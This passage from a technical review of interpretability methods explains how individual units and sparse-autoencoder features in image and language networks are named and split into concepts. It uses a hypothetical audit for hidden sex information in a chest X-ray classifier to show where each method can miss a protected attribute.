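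LINE also did best on a benchmark that generates images from a unit's name and checks whether those images activate the unit more than others do. On one standard network its average AUC was 0.97, against 0.88 for INVERT and 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect. The benchmark favours LINE because LINE chooses names by a similar measurement. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured how closely a unit's activation tracked the match between an image and the unit's name. The average correlation was below 0.1 for every method and network they tested, so even a good name seems to explain little of a unit's activation across all images.

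Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, sort a unit's top 20 images into groups, name each group separately, and likewise check the names against generated images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the activation itself, instead of words, to steer an image generator. For language models, the usual approach is to give another language model the passages that most strongly activate a unit and ask what they have in common. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, report that the answers are often too broad and vary with the prompt and the model that writes them.

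### How a protected attribute drops out

A method that chooses names from a list cannot report an attribute missing from that list. Mu and Andreas found a gender-sensitive unit in a network that predicts whether one sentence contradicts another. The unit tended to activate when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not. They could find this unit because their concept list included the 2,000 most common words in the data. For photographs, an auditor can use a collection such as UTKFace, which has labels for gender and ethnicity. *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps* (2023) reports using UTKFace to look for both attributes in a network that predicts age.

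A longer list helps only if it contains the right terms. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, object that lists of common English words are too coarse for fields such as medical diagnosis, and draw names from about two million Wikipedia categories instead. Methods without a fixed list can still miss an attribute. LINE searches for names that produce ever higher activation, so it tends to find a unit's strongest response and miss weaker ones. A model that describes images must also be able to recognise the attribute in them, and one trained on human captions is unlikely to have learned to recognise race in X-rays. The safest course is to add the protected attribute to the list, using labels from patient records.

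The choice of images matters as much as the choice of words. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection on 123 units with two different parts of Broden, and 60 of the units received very different names. One was named "pool table" with the first set of images and "horse" with the second. Some of these units may respond to both concepts, but the concept named with one set usually scored below 0.04 on the other, so a standard report would have left it out. Common concepts also appeared at different rates in the two sets, with dogs in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other.

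An audit can completely miss a protected attribute if its dataset lacks the relevant examples. If all the test X-rays come from men, no method can show that a unit responds differently to women. Hernandez and colleagues had to use unblurred photographs to look for face units in networks trained on blurred ones. An auditor who tested those networks only on the developer's blurred images could easily have concluded that they had no units for unblurred faces.

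The activation threshold determines which part of a unit's behaviour the auditor examines. Suppose a unit takes values between 9 and 10 for the 2% of patients with enlarged hearts, regardless of sex. For everyone else, it is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The 0.5% of X-rays with the highest activations all show enlarged hearts, and about half are of women, so nothing in them suggests a connection with sex. Yet for 98% of patients, the unit's value identifies their sex without error. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides a unit's activations into several ranges and finds a separate formula for each. One of those ranges could contain the difference between 0 and 1 in this example.

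The examples used to name a unit can change with the activation threshold. Zhou and colleagues argue that when strong activations are rare, most examples above a threshold are only just above it, so a slightly different threshold can replace many of them and suggest a different meaning. Their controlled test used a simple artificial distribution, so it doesn't show how often this happens with real images. An auditor can check how often it does by repeating the naming at several thresholds.

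Finally, a limit on the number of names can hide an attribute even when the unit detects it almost perfectly. If half the patients are women, the enlarged-heart unit has an AUC of about 0.98 for "female". Its AUC for "enlarged heart" is 1, so INVERT with one concept per name would report only the heart. Free-text descriptions have the same problem. Hernandez and colleagues describe a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, for which MILAN's description left out the cupcakes. Feldhus and Kopf note that most methods for units in language models also produce one description per unit. Some methods return several concepts, but an auditor who already knows which attributes matter, such as sex and race, can compute and report every unit's AUC for them, even if they aren't among the unit's top names.

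## Separating the concepts that share one unit

An AUC for "female" shows how well a unit distinguishes women from men, but not which of the unit's concepts is responsible. The unit may respond to sex itself, or to something more common in one sex, such as a breast implant. To find out, an auditor can try to split the unit's responses into separate concepts. Most methods for this start from inputs that activate the unit strongly, so they share the weakness of top examples, and their settings partly determine how many concepts they report.

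### Grouping the inputs

PRISM, which Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) present in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, gives each unit of a language model several descriptions instead of one:

1. Run a large text collection through the model and record the unit's average activation on each excerpt.
2. Take 1,000 excerpts spread across the top 1% of activations, instead of only the very highest.
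3. Convert each excerpt to a vector, using a separate model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors.
4. Sort the vectors into five clusters with k-means. This algorithm places k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
5. Give a language model the 20 most strongly activating excerpts from each cluster and ask what they have in common.

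OpenAI had listed unit 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly responding to a single concept. PRISM's descriptions had it responding to several, including quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

Kopf and colleagues tested 60 units in each of two language models. They had a language model write ten texts matching each description, then used AUC to measure how well the unit's activation separated those texts from 1,000 random ones. On GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for GPT-Explain, an earlier method that writes one description per unit. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best PRISM description reached 0.71 and the best other method 0.59. PRISM did no better than the best other method on features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained on a network's activations.

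PRISM has an advantage when it is scored on the best of its five descriptions. The first version of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* measures this advantage with a control on GPT-2 XL that gives each unit five descriptions written for other units. The best of those five still averaged 0.65, about the same as GPT-Explain's single genuine description. PRISM's own best descriptions scored 0.85, well above the control, so they do contain information about the units. But its average description scored only 0.65 on GPT-2 XL and 0.52 on Llama, barely above chance, so an auditor shouldn't treat each of the five as an established concept.

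PRISM also describes weak responses poorly. When PRISM took excerpts from the lowest quarter of a unit's activations, the best description averaged 0.69, compared with 0.68 for descriptions of randomly grouped sentences.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) groups explanations instead of inputs. A language model first writes broad explanations of a unit's strongest examples, and a second prompt splits these into single conditions, such as "activates at the symbol #". The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then groups conditions with similar meanings. It finds dense groups without being given their number, and it can leave out isolated points. The explanation nearest the centre of each group represents that group.

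NeuronScope then refines each representative in up to five rounds. In each round, a language model writes eight new versions, a second model uses each version to predict the unit's activations on other texts, and NeuronScope keeps the version whose predictions correlate best with the real activations. Liu and colleagues tested the 200 most frequently active units in each of four layers of three language models. Refinement raised the average correlation by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. They scored only one baseline, NeuronScope without refinement. The results therefore show that feedback from activations improves explanations, but they don't show that separating the concepts improves them.

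One worked example shows how the procedure can lose a concept. For unit 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, one of three initial explanations was entirely about calculation, with words such as "calculate" and "compute". None of the six final explanations mentions calculation, and three concern the symbol # or the start of a comment in computer code. The procedure dropped one candidate concept and counted close variants of another separately. If the lost explanation had been about women's names, the auditor would not have seen it in the final output.

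### Finding a direction for each concept

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, use the whole layer to separate the concepts that activate one of its units. They take the 100 images that most strongly activate the unit and record the activations of all the layer's units on each image. They first merge images whose activation vectors are close together, up to a chosen distance, which gives a number of clusters. K-means then forms that many clusters, and the team removes outliers and any cluster with fewer than five images. The concept vector for a cluster is the average of its activation vectors, rescaled to length 1:

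v = m / ‖m‖, where m is the average activation vector of the cluster

The auditor measures how strongly a new image expresses the concept by multiplying each of the image's activations by the matching entry of v and adding up the results.

The team applied this method to a late layer of Inception V3, an image network, with 2,048 units. Unit 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes, and the method found a direction for each. Three of the unit's top 100 images showed a net-like pattern, but the five-image minimum removed them. Only 52 of the 100 images remained after this step, so the two directions describe about half of the unit's strongest examples.

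Eight people then judged the images that best matched the concept vectors from the layer's first eight units. They always picked out an image that didn't belong, and they agreed with the proposed names in 97% of cases. This is good evidence that the strongest matches for each vector are coherent, but the participants did not judge weaker matches.

A concept vector can mix concepts. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that a vector for "red", found by training a linear classifier on examples of the concept, also meant "not green" and "not blue", because the concepts excluded one another. Averaging can cause a similar problem. Suppose one direction in the layer has the value 1 for men and −1 for women, and 80% of the images in an "office worker" cluster show men. The average in that direction is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the "office worker" vector also points towards "man". With equal numbers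 of women and men, the average is 0, even if the unit responds more strongly to one sex.

### Grouping by cause

A layer's activations reflect everything in an image, including things the unit ignores. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, give the example of a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Two images can activate it for the same reason but have very different activation vectors because one contains a boat and the other an aeroplane. PURE therefore groups images by which lower-layer units caused the activation. For each of the 100 most activating images, it computes the contribution of every unit i in the layer below:

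contribution of unit i = aᵢ × ∂a/∂aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the lower unit's activation and a is the activation of the unit under study. For the usual weighted sum, when the result is above zero, the lower unit's contribution is its weight times its activation. Suppose a unit receives input from a whisker detector with weight 2 and a headlight detector with weight 3.

| Image | Whisker activation | Headlight activation | Contributions | Unit's activation |
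|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 0 | (6, 0) | 6 |
| Car | 0 | 2 | (0, 6) | 6 |

The unit's activation is the same for both images, but the contributions are completely different. PURE runs k-means on the contribution vectors and treats each cluster as a separate "virtual" unit with its own circuit (the set of lower units that drives it). It assigns a new image to the cluster with the nearest centre. The interpretability company Goodfire also groups a unit's subcircuits and calls the groups modes.

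Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the second-to-last layer of three ResNets, a standard family of image networks. They cropped each image to the part relevant to the unit and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. PURE separated the images better than clustering the layer's activations did, and almost as well as clustering the vectors that DINOv2, a large image network, produced for the crops. PURE cleanly split one ResNet-50 unit that responded to both printed letters and orcas into one part for each concept.

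CLIP's groupings don't always match what the network treats as one concept. The appendix to *PURE* describes a unit that seemed to respond to triangular shapes in both dogs' ears and toy windmills, but CLIP put the dogs and windmills in separate groups. An auditor could make the same mistake and report one concept as two.

PURE leaves the network unchanged, so its virtual units are only labels for groups of images. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) instead replaces a polysemantic channel with several real ones. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) say in *DUNE* that this method needs labelled data and leaves a residual unit that nobody can interpret. Their own method, DUNE, needs no labels. It clusters contributions with HDBSCAN, then divides the original unit's incoming weights among new subunits. If a lower unit matters clearly more to one cluster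 than to the others, that cluster's subunit gets the whole weight from that lower unit. If no cluster or group of clusters stands out, all the subunits get equal shares. The subunits' weights add up to the originals, so their values before any cut-off at zero sum to the original unit's value.

On DINOv2, DUNE's subunits scored 64.9 out of 100 for the similarity of their 100 most activating images, compared with 36.2 for the original units. The network's classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Bağcı and colleagues also tested how well a single concept predicted a unit's activation across all test images, and the average correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.34. This is a large improvement, but a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in a unit's activation.

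Because DUNE's sum is exact, splitting a unit doesn't destroy any information about a protected attribute, but the information may end up where nobody would look for it. If a lower unit that tracks sex contributes equally to the cat and car clusters, DUNE gives half its weight to each subunit. The subunits labeled "cat" and "car" then both carry some information about sex.

### Splitting by activation strength

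Two concepts may also activate a unit to different degrees. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, use this in NeuronLens, which starts with inputs that already have concept labels. For each concept, it computes the average μ and standard deviation σ of the unit's activations on the labelled inputs and assigns the concept this range:

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

If the activations follow a normal distribution, the range covers almost 99% of them. To remove a concept, NeuronLens sets the unit to zero only when its activation falls within that concept's range.

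Haider and colleagues compared this with setting the same units to zero for every input. They used three main language models and five text classification datasets. The table shows how much GPT-2's accuracy fell on average when they tried to remove one category at a time.

| Dataset | Method | Fall for the target category | Fall for the other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, 4 news topics | Whole unit | 0.871 | 0.155 |
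| AG-News, 4 news topics | Range only | 0.849 | 0.063 |
| DBPedia-14, 14 article types | Whole unit | 0.810 | 0.154 |
| DBPedia-14, 14 article types | Range only | 0.782 | 0.015 |

The range method did nearly as much damage to the target as setting whole units to zero, and much less to the other categories. But the separation was far from complete. On AG-News, GPT-2's average confidence in the correct answer for the other categories fell by 0.223 with the range method, more than the 0.163 drop from zeroing whole units. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the other AG-News categories still fell by 0.484 with the range method, compared with 0.660 from zeroing.

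Some units do not have distinct activation ranges for different concepts. Haider and colleagues show that unit 675 in GPT-2 has almost identical activations for all four news topics, while the topics partly separate in unit 480. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) also reports that a unit's concept clusters overlap across segments of its activation.

Overlapping ranges don't show that a unit lacks information about an attribute. In the enlarged-heart unit from the previous section, the few very high values inflate the standard deviations, so NeuronLens would assign women a range of about −1.8 to 4.2 and men a range of about −3.1 to 3.5. Both ranges contain 1 and 0, the values that separate almost all the women from the men. Haider and colleagues found nearly normal distributions in GPT-2, but units with a cut-off at zero often have many activations of exactly zero. An auditor of such a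 network should plot the activations for each group, or compute the AUC, before relying on a range.

### How many concepts are there?

K-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, even if the data contain no separate groups. PRISM always produces five descriptions, and Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number may not capture every concept. Using more clusters improved the best description but lowered the average quality, because k-means split coherent patterns between clusters. PURE usually splits a unit in two, which worked badly for units that seemed to respond to three things.

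Some methods choose the number of concepts per unit automatically, but the result depends on other settings. In O'Mahony and colleagues' work, unit 1 responds to underwater scenes. Their method finds separate concepts for scuba divers and for scenes such as coral at one distance threshold, but only one concept at a higher threshold. NeuronScope reports about five concepts per unit in Llama 3.1 8B and just over two in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. That could reflect a real difference between the models, or just how many conditions the language model happened to write down.

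Estimates of the share of polysemantic units vary for similar reasons. O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the units they examined in the late layer of Inception V3. In its appendix, *PURE* identifies only a few hundred clear cases among 2,048 units in ResNet-50. The two studies use different networks but also different criteria, since O'Mahony and colleagues' method would count coral and scuba divers as two concepts.

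A common check on a clustering is the silhouette score. For each point, let a be the average distance to the other points in its cluster and b the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score for the whole clustering is the average over all points, and values near 1 indicate compact, well-separated clusters. Six points at 1, 2, 3, 101, 102 and 103 score 0.99 when split into {1, 2, 3} and {101, 102, 103}. But six evenly spaced points at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 still score 0.51 when split into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. A positive score is therefore not enough to show that a unit responds to two concepts, and the auditor needs to know what score to expect by chance.

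Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, try to provide that comparison. They take the 50 image patches that most strongly activate a unit, convert them to CLIP vectors, and run k-means with two to five clusters, keeping the number with the best silhouette score. They then compute three quantities:

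- S is the silhouette score.
- Q measures how closely the clusters match the images' class labels.
- D measures how clearly CLIP prefers one phrase over the next best for each cluster.

For each quantity, they generate 20 random versions of the data and compute how many standard deviations z the real score lies above the random average. They convert z to a number between 0 and 1 and multiply the three results:

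PSI = Ŝ × Q̂ × D̂, where each factor is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A unit at chance on all three gets 0.5³ = 0.125, and one two standard deviations above chance on all three gets 0.88³, or about 0.68.

The comparison for Q is sound, because shuffling the cluster assignments breaks any link with the class labels. The comparison for S, as Gupta and Kumar describe it, cannot work, because they rotate all the vectors together. Rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so it cannot change the silhouette score of a given clustering. Yet they report that S separates real units in the last block of ResNet-50 from the random versions with an AUC of 1.000. Either their code differs from their description, or the result is an artefact. A better comparison would draw random points from a single group with the same average and spread as the real vectors.

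The full index reached an AUC of 0.987 in the same test. Even if that figure is right, it shows that units differ from random data, not that they respond to unrelated concepts. A unit that responds only to dogs could score well if the images that activate it cluster by breed.

Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring units by replacing the patch that activated each unit most. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, while one from the unit's other cluster lowered it. This supports the claim that the clusters differ in a way that affects the unit's activation. But the drop is puzzling, because a unit that responds strongly to both concepts should stay active after either swap. The new patch may not have fit the rest of the image.

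The index is also unstable. Rankings of units based on 40 patches correlated at only about 0.42 with rankings based on 50, and changing the text model gave a correlation of 0.21 for D. An auditor could use a high score to choose units for closer study, but a low score isn't a good reason to skip a unit.

### What the methods would reveal to an auditor

The table applies each method to a photograph classifier in which one of a unit's clusters is named "office worker". For chest X-rays, the corresponding name might be "enlarged heart". PRISM and NeuronScope were designed for text, so an auditor would first have to adapt them to images.

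| Method | What it needs | A rare or weak second concept | Sex within the "office worker" cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Activations, a large collection of inputs, a describing model | Misses responses below the top 1%; may merge rare ones | Appears only if the describing model mentions it |
| NeuronScope | The same, plus a model that predicts activations | May drop it when grouping explanations | Appears only if an early explanation mentions it and survives |
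| Concept vectors | Activations of the whole layer | Drops clusters with fewer than five images | May tilt the vector without changing its name |
| PURE | Weights and activations | Misses it if it is absent from the top 100 images | Appears if the auditor compares women's and men's contributions |
| DUNE | Weights and activations | May leave rare patterns unclustered | May spread across several subunits |
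| NeuronLens | Activations and a label for every concept | Can find it if the inputs have labels and the ranges differ | Appears if sex is one of the labels and the ranges differ |
| Polysemanticity index | Activations, class labels and CLIP | Misses it if it is absent from the top 50 patches | Does not appear, since the index only scores clusters |

PURE and DUNE give the most useful evidence about where a response comes from, but they require white-box access. NeuronLens is the only one of the seven that starts with the attribute the auditor cares about. The others look for the main differences among strongly activating inputs, and sex may be a small difference compared with the rest of the image.

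Suppose a unit adds the contributions of a desk detector and a detector for women's faces. The contributions are (8, 1) for a woman at a desk and (8, 0) for a man at a desk. The cosine similarity of these vectors is 0.99, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. It was 0 for the cat and car in the earlier example. A clustering method would almost certainly put the woman and the man in the same cluster, and "office worker" would be a reasonable name for it. Yet the unit's activation is 9 for the woman and 8 for the man. If all the office photographs follow this pattern, the activation perfectly separates women from men within the cluster.

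The auditor can find this by splitting every cluster by sex, using labels for the people in the photographs, and comparing the activations and contributions of the two groups. The auditor can also compare the share of women in a cluster named "office worker" with their share among all office workers in the collection. If women make up 90% of the cluster but only half of the office workers, the name is incomplete. If they make up 90% of both, the comparison can't show whether the unit responds to sex, and the auditor needs more photographs of men at desks.

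## Choosing between the network's own units and learned features

Clustering splits one unit at a time, and the hospital's classifier has 1,024 units in its last layer. Since about 2023, many researchers have instead trained a second model that converts a whole layer into a longer list of numbers, called learned features, hoping that each will track one concept. In the autumn of 2026, several groups argued that the second model is often unnecessary because the units are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. An auditor has to choose between the units and the learned features, and can miss a protected attribute in either, for different reasons.

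### Why researchers turned away from units

The case for learned features begins with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores each concept as a direction in activation space. When the concept is present, the network adds a multiple of that direction to the layer's activations. The direction doesn't have to line up with a single unit. In the table, an enlarged heart raises one unit by 2 and another by 1, and being female raises the same units by 1 and 2.

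| Patient | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man, normal heart | 0 | 0 |
| Man, enlarged heart | 2 | 1 |
| Woman, normal heart | 1 | 2 |
| Woman, enlarged heart | 3 | 3 |

Both units respond to both concepts, so no single-concept name fits either of them. Yet two weighted sums recover the concepts exactly:

enlarged heart = (2 × unit 1 − unit 2) / 3

female = (2 × unit 2 − unit 1) / 3

These units are polysemantic without any superposition, because there are as many units as concepts. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, which is a possible explanation for it. It lists three ways a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. In one of them, the concepts lie at right angles to each other but not along the units.

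Superposition starts when concepts outnumber units. If a pacemaker raises both units by 2, activations of (3, 3) could mean a woman with an enlarged heart, or a man whose pacemaker signal is 1.5 times its usual strength. A network can work despite this ambiguity if the concepts are sparse, meaning that each is present in few inputs, because confusing combinations are then rare. A layer with hundreds of units could also hold far more concepts than units, with little overlap between any two concepts, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions (Bal, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, 2026).

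If a network works this way, labelling its units one by one won't produce clean concepts, however careful the auditor is. The auditor has to find the directions first. Sparsity suggests searching for a long list of directions, only a few of which are needed for any one input.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy a layer's activations h by way of a longer list f, in which only a few entries may differ from zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give the general form. An encoder computes the list, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from it:

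f = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The W's are matrices of weights, the b's are constants, and σ usually sets negative values to zero. Each entry of f is the value of one learned feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. In the original design, training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is λ times the sum of the feature values, so it penalises using many features at once. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values.

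For the first two concepts above, the encoder can hold the two weighted sums and the decoder the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2). A man with an enlarged heart has h = (2, 1), which gives f = (1, 0), a perfect copy and a loss of λ. Adding the pacemaker requires a different encoder. This one identifies each concept correctly when it occurs alone:

enlarged heart = max(0, unit 1 − unit 2)

female = max(0, unit 2 − unit 1)

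pacemaker = max(0, unit 1 + unit 2 − 3)

For a woman with an enlarged heart, however, the first two features are 0 and the third is 3. An auditor reading the features would conclude that the X-ray showed a pacemaker and would find no sign that the patient was a woman. Real layers have more units, so concepts should interfere with each other less. But the method is designed for rare concepts, and sex suits it poorly because half the patients are women and nearly every other concept regularly occurs in them.

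The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are, an effect called shrinkage. With λ = 1, the loss for the man with an enlarged heart is 5(1 − f)² + f, where f is the value of the heart feature. The minimum is at f = 0.9, below the correct value of 1. Bal measured shrinkage by keeping an autoencoder's choice of active features and adjusting only their values. For an autoencoder with the penalty, the best values were 22.5% higher on average, and using them removed 91% of the copying error. For TopK, the average value hardly changed. An auditor who sets a threshold on feature values therefore needs to know which kind of autoencoder produced them.

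### How an autoencoder can make an attribute look absent

The autoencoder's copy ĥ is never perfect, and its features don't capture whatever the copy leaves out. Training reduces the largest errors first, so it can miss an attribute that changes the activations only slightly. Suppose that women and men differ by 0.1 along one direction of length 1. If the autoencoder reconstructs everyone at the midpoint, the squared error is only 0.05² = 0.0025 per patient. When half the patients are women, adding a feature for sex lowers the loss only if λ is below 0.1. But if nothing else varies along that direction, anyone with the original activations can identify every patient's sex.

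An autoencoder that copies activations accurately doesn't necessarily learn good features either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial activations from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 4,096 features on them, so most concepts could not have a feature of their own. They scored each feature as a detector of its closest concept using F1, which combines precision (the share of the feature's activations that are correct) and recall (the share of the concept's cases that the feature catches). The best-scoring design reached about 0.88, although it copied the activations relatively poorly, and the design that copied them most accurately had poor features. Ordinary probes trained on the original activations for the 4,096 most common concepts averaged 0.974. Allowing more of an autoencoder's features to be active at once raised recall but lowered precision.

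This was a favourable test for autoencoders because every concept was a direction. Real networks could be harder, and developers who train an autoencoder on one don't have a list of true concepts to score it against.

A feature can also fail to activate on some cases that its name covers. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders on language models, describes a feature for words that start with S. It might activate on 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary-looking 5% because other features cover those cases instead. This is called absorption, and it happens when one concept implies another. For example, if almost everyone with a breast implant is a woman, an autoencoder can represent a woman with an implant using one active feature instead of two, by building the female direction into "implant" and leaving "female" at zero.

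Researchers measure this with an absorption score, and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) works through an example. If the main feature misses three of a concept's ten cases and other features cover those three, the score is 30%. A "female" feature that doesn't activate for some women is a problem for the hospital if anyone uses it to count women or to erase information about sex. Worse, if enough specific features each respond to some of the women in its place, there may be no general "female" feature left to find.

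Some concepts cannot have a single feature at all. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove when one feature with a cut-off at zero can be active for exactly the inputs that have a concept. It requires that the smallest shape without dents around those inputs' activations doesn't touch the corresponding shape around the rest. The four-patient example from earlier, in which a patient is a woman when the product of two activations is positive, fails this condition, because both shapes contain the point (0, 0). Two features can do it together:

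f₁ = max(0, 1 − h₁ + h₂)

f₂ = max(0, 1 + h₁ − h₂)

Both features are active for every woman, but only one is active for each man. An auditor who names features individually would have no reason to connect either with sex. The proof concerns what features can represent, so training might not find this pair.

### Features that point the right way but stay silent

Researchers often count a concept as recovered by an autoencoder if one of the decoder directions has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the concept's known direction. Bal checked whether features matched this way become active when their concept is present. The test network had to fit 32 artificial concepts into 8 units and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained autoencoders with 128 features on the network's activations, then presented each of the 22 concepts alone 500 times.

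In a well-trained autoencoder, the best-matching feature was never active for 2 of the 22 concepts (9%). In a deliberately degraded one, it was never active for 17 (77%). Bal's abstract presents the 77% as a share of the features that passed the 0.90 mark, but it is a share of all 22 best matches, and Bal names only one of the 17 silent features as having passed. When Bal retrained both autoencoders and counted only the matches that passed, 2 of 22 were silent in the well-trained one (again 9%) and 3 of 18 in the degraded one (17%).

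All five silent matches in the second experiment occurred because the network had stored pairs of concepts in opposite directions and the autoencoder had learned one feature for each pair. Such a feature has a similarity of 1 with one concept and −1 with the other, so both look like perfect matches when the sign is ignored. But the encoder sets negative values to zero, so the feature is active for only one of them. Better training doesn't help, because it only makes the match more exact.

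Sex could easily take this form, with women at one end of a direction and men at the other. The autoencoder might then have a feature that is active only for men. An auditor looking for a feature that is active on women's X-rays would find none, even though the men's feature identifies women by being inactive. The auditor should therefore compare how often each feature is active in each group, which takes a single pass through the data.

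Setting features to zero doesn't solve the problem. In one small artificial network, Bal found that zeroing a silent feature had no effect, as expected, but forcing it to a negative value strongly and specifically raised the concept it had failed to detect. Bal also audited a published autoencoder for the language model GPT-2-small. Only 7 of 83 concepts passed a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven features was silent, but seven is too few to estimate a rate. More worryingly, a single feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

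### Features that still mix concepts

*Position* (2025) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Many learned features don't meet this definition. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared two language models with autoencoders trained on them. For each concept in a dataset, they listed the 80 units or features with the highest average activation, then computed the share that appeared on every concept's list. When the concepts were four parts of speech, this share was about 38% for the original model and 18% for an autoencoder with about 16,000 features.

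They also measured how much a unit's activations differ between concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for parts of speech was 0.343 in the original model, 0.539 with the same autoencoder, and 0.600 with one four times as large. The autoencoders clearly helped, but left a good deal of overlap. Some of it may be harmless, since a feature that responds to all four parts of speech might be tracking something they have in common. The "neurons" in this comparison are entries in the vector that a language model passes from layer to layer, not the units inside its layers, so the study doesn't show that features are better than those units.

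A single direction may not correspond to a single concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found one vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. If that is common, knowing a feature's direction is not enough to tell what the feature does.

### The case for reading the units

The 2026 argument for units mainly concerns those in the MLP blocks of language models. An MLP block is a part of each layer that takes weighted sums and passes them through a non-linear step, much like the unit formula at the start of this report. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these units are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. They used this result to trace a model's computations from unit to unit without training a second model.

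*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, makes the broadest version of the argument. Cammarata worked on *Zoom In* and now believes that the paper misread its evidence. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no units that people could interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the last layer's units became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser units, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds.

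The most telling result is that small networks combined related concepts, because superposition predicts that a network short of units will combine unrelated ones. Cammarata also takes back the main example of superposition in *Zoom In*, a car detector that seemed to be spread across a set of dog units so that later units could recover it. According to Cammarata, no later unit reads that combination.

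This is the strongest evidence from an image classifier in this dispute, but it depends on a judgement of what counts as easy to interpret. It also doesn't fit well with the few hundred clearly polysemantic units that Dreyer and colleagues found in a late layer of ResNet-50, a newer design than InceptionV1. A modern architecture is probably not enough to make every unit easy to interpret.

In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each unit's positive and negative activations separately. A preliminary audit estimated that about 90% of these signed units have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to growth during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final unit might think its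 responses were unrelated.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested related claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or part of one) through only a few of its many groups of units, called experts. They ran three kinds of test:

- Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.
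- When they grouped the circuits that drive each unit into modes, most units had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others.
- AI agents wrote a description of each unit. From the description, another model could tell text that activated the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from switching the unit off.

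Tigges and colleagues accept that some units are polysemantic, and their appendix describes a unit for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Their results are about strong activations, which have most of the effect on the model's output. An audit for absence can't ignore weak activations, because a probe can use a small but consistent difference in activation between women and men.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what units contribute instead of what activates them. An MLP unit multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running vector that all layers read from and add to. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promoted the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the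 password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote one of the Gospels. The unit looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though its output is the same in both cases.

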